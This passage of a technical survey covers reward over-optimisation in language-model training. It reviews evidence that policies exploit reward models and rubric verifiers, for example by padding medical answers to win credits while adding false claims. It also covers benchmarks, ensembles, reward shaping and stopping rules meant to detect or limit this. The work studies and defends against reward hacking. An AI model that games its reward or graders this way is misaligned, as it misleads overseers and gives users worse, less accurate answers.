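The bound also doesn't predict a fall in quality. In the proof that a policy can achieve such gains, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and a policy trained on that proxy gets, on average, exactly the gold reward the proxy predicts. Over-optimisation happens because real reward models sometimes give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, when an ideal one would give it an average score.

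To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. The first two were too close to tell apart for this proxy. The results are strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the square root of log M, which comes mainly from the larger proxies.

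The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from the added variety. Many real preference datasets have only a few comparisons per prompt. The team reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning but didn't train any policies, and it left tests with human preferences to future work.

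### Do these results apply to real raters?

The rise and fall in quality is real, since it also appears when quality isn't measured by a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found it when people judged the outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where quality is measured by whether the answer is right.

Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments come closest to a full test, because they combine human labels with a known true reward. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm at a drawer, without knowing which clip was better. The labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the researcher could decide, and the resulting reward model was 97% accurate on held-out pairs. The starting policy opened the drawer in 10 out of 10 attempts. Gentle search against the reward model opened it in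 20 out of 20 attempts, but hard search failed in all 20. Hard search against the true reward opened the drawer every time.

The trouble seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 out of 10 attempts when the team put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when the team did this for only the easier pairs. The result is worrying for chatbots because developers such as the InstructGPT team have dropped ties before training. But it comes from small networks and one simulated drawer, so chatbot developers should test it before changing their practice.

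The exact numbers in the model-based studies are much less likely to carry over. Gao and colleagues' gold model always gave consistent labels, while two people often disagree about the same pair. Their gold and proxy models were also both built on GPT-3, so they may have made the same mistakes, and the gold model may have missed exploits that a person would notice. Both differences suggest that over-optimisation against real raters' preferences could start sooner than the scaling laws imply. But the gold model can also be wrong about strange text, so some of the measured decline may come from its errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that when researchers measure several judges' errors against one stronger judge, the stronger judge's random error shows up in every measurement, so the judges seem to share a weakness that they may not have.

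Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment shows how far a gold model's judgements can diverge from what readers want. In one of their most successful runs, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. The gold model compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition. The study's main finding was that reward models that answered directly usually trained better policies than those that reasoned first. But when the team asked a different language model to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred those trained with direct-answering reward models in only 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

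The larger problem is that raters make mistakes too. The total error of a reward model has two parts:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{truth} = (\text{proxy} - \text{raters' verdict}) + (\text{raters' verdict} - \text{truth})$$

More comparisons and larger reward models reduce only the first part, but a policy can exploit either part. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the second part, because it defines the gold model's scores as the truth.

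In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward for passing two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts on the programs, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The reward was a good proxy for human judgement by the usual standard, yet training against it raised people's approval far more than it raised correctness.

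The flaws in Wen and colleagues' work make the size of this effect uncertain. A policy probably exploits raters less when it can also earn reward by being right, as in the reading experiment that *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* corrected. But when raters can't tell whether an answer is right, their approval may keep rising throughout training, and a plot of it would show no peak.

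## Can over-optimisation be predicted or stopped?

Developers can't yet reliably predict which reward models a policy will exploit. Several measures delay or reduce the damage, but none corrects an error that all the raters, or all the reward models in use, share. Developers therefore also need to check quality during training with judges whose verdicts aren't used in the reward.

### How reward-model benchmarks work

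A reward-model benchmark is a set of answers with a known order of quality, and a reward model's score is how often it reproduces that order. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, no longer separates good reward models from very good ones. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently score higher on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

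*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the results of the best model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork series, which averaged 84.1%.

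| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the right answer | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on which answers were accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u | 160 | A program checked the rule | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among models, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
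| Staying on topic | 495 | A language model wrote the wrong answers to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | The team wrote the questions and checked the answers | 81.2% |

The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both far above a wrong answer. These questions test for arbitrary preferences among right answers, which can reduce the variety of a policy's outputs.

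Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models as judges and reported 93.4% for a version of GPT-5, but it left out the ties and split each remaining item into three pairs. A judge that gets 94% of pairs right would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only about 83% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

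Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether style misleads a reward model. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts, each with three good answers and three bad ones. In its hard pairs, the bad answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs, the good answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older Skywork model that scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing, and a newer one that scored 91.9% and 70.1%. *Patterning in Practice* also changed the training of a similar reward model to reduce its bias. That model's score rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on the hard pairs but fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on the easy ones.

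Benchmarks from 2026 are more specialised. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one for document-length answers and another for following an individual user's criteria. For law, Franzone, Noël and colleagues built LegalRewardBench, described in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026). It has 1,220 pairs of answers to 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. A language model, rather than a lawyer, labelled the answers. When other language models judged the pairs, 91.7% kept the same winner, but this doesn't show that a lawyer would have chosen it. An unrelated benchmark, also called *LegalRewardBench* (2026), shows each pair to language-model judges in both orders, because they can favour an answer for its position.

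### Why disagreement limits measurable accuracy

RewardBench 2 includes few questions of taste, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a reward model judges essays or advice. Benchmarks built on people's preferences are closer to those tasks, but even a perfect reward model can't score 100% on them.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, about 84% of people must prefer the more popular answer, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A perfect reward model would always choose that answer and match a single rater's vote 84% of the time. But raters would also agree 73% of the time if everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect model would then match a single rater's vote only 73% of the time.

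The ceiling can therefore be from 73% to 84%, so a score of 75% could be nearly perfect or fairly poor. Using the majority of three votes as the label raises an 84% ceiling to 93% but leaves a 73% ceiling unchanged.

Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. If so, the labels are least reliable on the close pairs that a strong policy tends to produce. Dropping those pairs would raise the benchmark score but also remove the cases that matter most late in training.

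This ceiling may partly explain a large gap in Lai and colleagues' results. The judges that scored at least 90% on pairs from RewardBench 2 scored only 63% to 70% on pairs from PPE, a benchmark that includes ordinary users' votes between chatbots.

### Why accuracy predicts training gains poorly

A reward model's accuracy predicts fairly well how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the results correlated with the models' RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Most of these tasks had right answers, so the correlation could be weaker for open-ended ones.

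RewardBench 2 scores are a worse guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised this average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring ones did much worse, because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. The team therefore advises developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. The team also reported the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each run, which hides any later decline.

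The relationship was even weaker when Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models. With another reward model as the gold standard, the correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. (In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already found a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and training results.)

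One reason is that some mistakes do no harm, and a few even help. Suppose a policy writes excellent poems 1% of the time, decent ones 20% and bad ones 79%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. In a simplified model of training, the push towards each kind of poem is

$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward})$$

This push is 0.016 for the excellent poems and 0.284 for the decent ones, so the policy mostly learns to write decent poems and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores decent poems at −1, only the excellent ones get a positive push. That mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but speeds up learning.

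Shang and colleagues propose a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training won't encourage that answer. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was below 0.4.

Benchmark accuracy also doesn't always predict whether training will fail completely. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against two language-model judges with nearly equal scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following.

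That collapse explains much of why the reported correlation between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the policies' final performance is only 0.37. For the other six judges, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.81. Six judges is a small sample, but the result suggests that accuracy can predict ordinary differences in performance without predicting reward hacking.

Lai and colleagues argue that checking the judge's reasons would have warned of the collapse. When the judge behind the collapse chose the right answer on HelpSteer3, its explanation missed the main reason 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the other judge. For example, it might have praised a sympathetic reply for its bullet points. Counting only verdicts with sound reasons raised the correlation with final performance to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference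 reasons and decided which explanations matched them. The test also doesn't work for an ordinary reward model, which gives only a number.

Testing a reward model with best-of-n sampling may not reveal the problem either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-n, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to encourage longer answers, while its 72-billion-parameter model kept answer length much more stable. A short trial run with the intended policy is therefore a better test than another benchmark.

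### Scores also need to be far enough apart

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be slow to train a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure how widely it separates the policy's answers to a prompt:

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn from the policy. The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

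Multiplying every score by ten would also raise the variance, so the researchers put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The remaining differences in variance matter because a reward model may score gibberish far below any poem but give nearly equal scores to the poems the policy writes.

The test used a policy of 2.8 billion parameters and a separate reward model as the gold standard. The other reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset.

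| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on both, half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, but scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

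The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one learned reward model worked better than the gold reward. After one epoch, improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations seem to rest on only six reward models, including the artificial one, so their exact values mean little.

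High variance doesn't protect against over-optimisation. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. In another experiment, an inaccurate reward model with high variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in gold reward. Variance mainly affects how fast the policy changes, so a developer also needs an accurate reward model to make sure the policy improves.

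### Ensembles and worst-case scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Their scores can be combined in several ways, including

$$\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k), \qquad \min(r_1,\dots,r_k), \qquad \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose five reward models score a gushing poem at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and −0.5, and all score a good poem at about 1.0. The gushing poem has the higher mean, 1.46. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, so the gushing poem gets −0.5 and the good poem wins. The third formula subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. With λ at 1, the gushing poem gets 0.49 and the good poem, whose scores barely vary, stays at about 1.0.

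*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested these methods with five reward models in an experiment similar to that of Gao and colleagues. In best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

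Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. If each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{k}$$

If the shared and independent parts of the error start out with equal variance, averaging five models reduces the total error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. Worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest of the models' scores, doesn't help with the shared part either. If all five models overrate a gushing poem, its lowest score will still be too high.

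*Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When all the reward models favoured lists, for example, the policy learned to write too many lists.

Worst-case scoring may also penalise a good but unusual answer because one model scores it too low. Using different base models and different groups of raters could make the ensemble more varied, but a low score might then reflect one group's values rather than an error.

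Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble could also make it less likely that scores are too close together. But averaging can bring them closer. When *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) averaged the scores for separate criteria, the variance was 0.10, compared with 0.17 for accuracy alone and 0.20 for instruction-following alone. A developer should therefore check the variance of the combined score, as well as its accuracy, before training.

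### Averaging the models' weights

Running five reward models costs about five times as much as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by combining the models' parameters into a single model:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

Averaging the parameters of several reward models usually requires that they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their parameters don't correspond. Averaging tends to preserve features that all the models learned and weaken quirks that only one learned, such as a memorised wrong label.

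*WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) tested weight-averaged reward models on summarisation. A policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. An AI judge chose the winners, so the result may partly reflect that judge's preferences. Weight averaging also keeps any bias that all the models learned from the same data, and it produces only one score, so developers can't use disagreement between models as a warning.

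### Reward shaping

Reward shaping changes the scores before training uses them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a 2025 paper by Fu and colleagues, recommends a reward with an upper limit that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method compares each answer's score with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$R = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward can be set to the probability, as predicted by a Bradley–Terry model, that a rater would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. An answer that scores 1 point above the reference then gets a reward of 0.73, one that scores 5 points above gets 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above gets 0.99995. The policy therefore gains almost no extra reward from the most extreme scores.

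The limit is particularly useful against rare, enormous errors. In the earlier example, a worthless answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing scored 1,000. With shaping, its reward can't exceed 1. If it gets 1, ordinary answers get 0.5, and the KL penalty's β is 0.1, ideal training makes the worthless answer about 150 times as likely, so it still appears only about once in 6,700 answers.

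Fu and colleagues tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter policy with two preference datasets. The method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was at least 5 percentage points higher than competing methods', and the policy resisted reward hacking through two full epochs of training.

Shaping leaves the reward model's ranking of answers unchanged, including any mistakes, so best-of-n still picks the same answer. If the reward model scores a gushing poem at 2, a good poem at 1 and the reference at 0, shaping reduces the gap between the two poems from 1 to 0.15. With β at 0.1, ideal training still multiplies the gushing poem's odds over the good one by about 4.5, compared with 22,000 without shaping. This gives the developer more time to notice the mistake, but a policy trained for long enough may still exploit it. Shaping also brings the scores of very good answers closer together, which can make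 it harder for the policy to improve further.

### Collecting new judgements as the policy changes

Another remedy is to have raters judge the policy's latest answers. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. As the chatbot improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had learned from, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of training.

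The gushing poems show why this can work. When they make up 1% of the policy's output, about 2% of random pairs include one. If training raises their share to 52%, about 77% of pairs do. If raters dislike them, the next batch contains many comparisons that they lose, and the new reward model can learn to score them lower.

In a newer experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on the existing dataset was the most accurate of the learned ones on that dataset's answers but the least accurate on the policy's. They found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. But they sampled the policy's answers only once, before training, and a gold reward model supplied the labels. The experiment therefore supports using the policy's own answers but doesn't measure the benefit of repeated rounds of labelling by people. Skywork's eight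 rounds of relabelling don't measure it either, because they used public pairs rather than a changing policy's answers.

Collecting new judgements doesn't correct a preference that the raters share, such as the one for agreeable answers that probably shaped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update. It can also make things worse if the policy's mistakes become harder to spot, because raters will then approve more wrong answers in every round.

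For tasks with checkable facts, a developer can give some pairs in each batch to experts with more time and better tools. If the experts' choices increasingly differ from the ordinary raters' choices, the policy may be learning to exploit what the ordinary raters miss. The developer should also keep some pairs from earlier batches to detect rater drift and to check that the new reward model still ranks those pairs correctly.

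### Monitoring and stopping rules

In Lai and colleagues' experiment, regular tests of the policy revealed the collapse, but the reward did not. For open-ended tasks, such tests need raters who supplied none of the training labels and, where possible, have different weaknesses from the raters who did. Another group of hurried crowdworkers would probably miss the same errors as the first, but a doctor with a reference book might catch them.

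People can't judge every checkpoint, so developers can also use a held-out judge, a reward model or language model not used in training. It should have a different base model and different training data from the reward model used in training. Developers can run it often and have human raters look at the answers when its scores start to fall while the reward rises. If its scores also rise, the two models may share a bias, so people still need to check some checkpoints.

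Small tests can easily miss a decline. If raters prefer one checkpoint to another 55% of the time, it takes about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When a developer picks the best of many checkpoints, its score is also likely to be partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and raters compare each with the starting policy on 800 prompts, the highest win rate will be nearly 3 percentage points too high on average, so the developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

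Fixing the stopping rule in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A developer might decide to stop if independent raters prefer an earlier checkpoint in two tests in a row, or if answers become more than 20% longer with no gain in quality. The rule can also include a limit on KL divergence. For 1,000 relevant comparisons, the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues gives a limit of about 7 nats as a starting point for tests.

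The rule should also specify what happens when the measures disagree. Such a rule could have required OpenAI to delay the GPT-4o update until someone had investigated the expert testers' doubts.

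## Do expert-written rubrics give a safer reward?

Expert-written rubrics make a reward easier to inspect, but so far there is little evidence that they make it much harder to exploit. In training, a language model called a verifier checks each answer against the rubric's weighted criteria, and a formula turns the results into a reward. Developers can see which criteria an answer met, whereas an ordinary reward model gives them only a number. But a policy can still exploit the verifier's mistakes and anything the expert forgot to list.

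### How experts write and check criteria

Arora, Wei and colleagues built the best-known example, HealthBench, in 2025. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each one. An answer can gain points for advising the user to see a health professional, for example, or lose points for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did something similar for law and finance. Their 182 professionals produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria:

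1. A professional writes a question based on their own work or on what clients ask them.
2. The same person writes 10 to 30 criteria. Each must check one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to apply it.
3. For each criterion, the writer picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight between −10 and +10.
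4. A second expert reviews and edits the work, and software checks that the criteria follow the rules.
5. An independent expert marks each final criterion as valid or not.

The independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This test was fairly easy, because another expert had already edited the criteria and approving a criterion is easier than thinking of one. The acceptance rate is also weak evidence that the rubrics were complete.

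Agreement was lower when two experts judged whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589 across 101 tasks. That is only slightly above the roughly 0.5 that careful people seem to reach when choosing between two whole answers, although the tasks were very different. Two language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.603 and 0.605), and a third agreed slightly less (0.535). A good verifier may therefore be about as reliable as a second expert, but many verdicts would still be disputed.

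A rubric also reflects its writer's views. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about what a chatbot should do for a distressed user would probably have written three different rubrics. Experts usually write their criteria before seeing the policy's outputs, but people often change their criteria once they start grading.

Expert rubrics are also hard to produce in large numbers. *ProfBench* (2025), which has expert rubrics for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, explains that such collections tend to be small because the work is slow and suitable professionals are hard to recruit. Training often uses tens of thousands of prompts, so developers mostly have language models write the rubrics.

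### From criteria to a reward

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones, for example when someone asks how much of a common painkiller they can safely take.

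| Criterion | Weight | Padded answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the main side effects | +3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | +2 | Yes | No |
| Falsely claims it is safe with any amount of alcohol | −4 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 10/14 = 0.71 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The padded answer scores higher even though it contains a dangerous false claim. The order would reverse only if that claim had a weight of −6 or lower. HealthBench's own formula divides the net points by the positive points alone, which still puts the padded answer ahead, 0.60 to 0.50.

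Even a small gap in reward can matter, because most of the studies in this section train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are padded and half are short, the padded ones get +1 and the short ones −1, whether the original gap was 0.07 or 0.7.

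The padded answer would get a perfect score if the verifier missed the false claim or if the rubric's writer had not thought to list it.

### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the policies' answers against them. For the comparison policies, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

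Rubrics gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, rather than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

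GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain could come from learning what this grader scores highly or fails to detect. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with machine-written ones. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

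| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics trained a policy about as well as the best machine-written ones. But the language model wrote its rubrics from a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance, so this doesn't show that expertise is unnecessary. It suggests that an expert might contribute nearly as much by approving one good answer as by writing a whole rubric. The experiment didn't test which policy was safer or compare the rubrics with a reward model trained on human judgements.

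### When the policy exploits the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical or science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

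Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and calculated

$$\text{wrongly credited share} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three models rejected}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the three models, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
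| Wrongly credited share, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrongly credited share, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy: start, peak, end | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the three models' scores levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its figures don't support that). This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria.

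The share of mistaken credits could have risen from 39% to 65% even if the policy wasn't getting better at fooling the verifier. The measure covers only new credits, and a policy that has stopped improving earns few genuine ones, while random changes in its answers still produce some mistaken ones. The fall on HealthBench is better evidence of harm.

The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. An example of the first kind is passing an answer that gives only a recommendation when the criterion also requires the reason for it. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria into single points should help with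 the first kind, but probably not with the other two.

The strong verifier's 92% agreement may also overstate its reliability. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, it scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1), compared with 76.3 for the weak verifier. The three leading models scored only about 80 to 81. The gap between the two verifiers is much narrower when they are compared with human grades, perhaps because the strong verifier shares some of the leading models' mistakes.

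### A warning sign without an outside judge

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose another measure, the self-internalisation gap. It compares how the policy writes when it is given the rubric with how it writes when it isn't.

They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric and when it can't:

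$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write the kind of answer it would give with the rubric, even when the rubric is absent.

In all four runs, the gap had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the three models' scores, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of when the scores reached theirs. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop training.

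This could be an easy way to decide when to stop training against a weak verifier. But the measure uses the rubric as its target, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the answers appeared to have got worse on other tests.

In the same experiment, putting the rubric in the untrained medical policy's instructions raised its score with the three models from 0.25 to 0.75. Training against the weak verifier never raised the no-rubric score above 0.38.

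### When the rubric leaves things out

Even an error-free verifier can only apply the criteria it is given. To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the original medical policy with the one trained under the strong verifier. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The table gives the models' average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first set of prompts had mostly machine-written rubrics, and the second came from HealthBench.

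| Quality | Medical prompts, before and after | HealthBench prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56, 5.63 | 4.60, 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85, 4.00 | 4.78, 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71, 2.80 | 5.42, 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91, 4.82 | 5.82, 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76, 5.61 | 5.11, 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91, 3.89 | 4.64, 4.41 |

An imbalance in the criteria probably explains this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those for what to include carried 90.2% of the weight, and those for what to avoid carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead. In the painkiller example, a similar balance would give the false claim a weight of about −1. The padded answer would then score 0.91 and the short one 0.55.

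The policy changed as expected from this imbalance. It met 42.5% of the "include" criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length. For a given prompt, answers that met more "include" criteria made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no larger. The extra errors may therefore come mainly from writing more, though a patient would still read more false statements.

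The 78.4% figure probably overstates the problem. When judging without a rubric, the models had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. This is sensible, but it favours the original policy. No people compared the answers, and each set-up had only one training run.

Physicians' rubrics did better in this respect. On HealthBench, criteria for what to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight. Among prompts with a clear winner under both methods, judging with and without the physicians' rubric gave the same winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the mostly machine-written rubrics. This is the best evidence here that expert rubrics are safer, but it is indirect because the prompts were different and the policy had not trained against the physicians' criteria.

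### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a rubric harder to exploit by randomly dropping some of a prompt's criteria at each training step and calculating the reward from the rest. They score all the answers in a group on the same criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

If one of the four criteria in the painkiller example is dropped, the padded answer wins when the missing criterion is the +5 or the −4, and the short answer wins when it is the +3 or the +2. In a GRPO group with equal numbers of padded and short answers, these effects would cancel out on average, leaving padding with no advantage. Real rubrics won't balance this neatly, but dropping criteria should make a trick that depends on a few of them raise the reward less reliably.

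The team trained policies against GPT-4o-mini and measured their quality with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts from other datasets. The team tested medical policies on a difficult subset of HealthBench and science policies on a benchmark called ResearchQA. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

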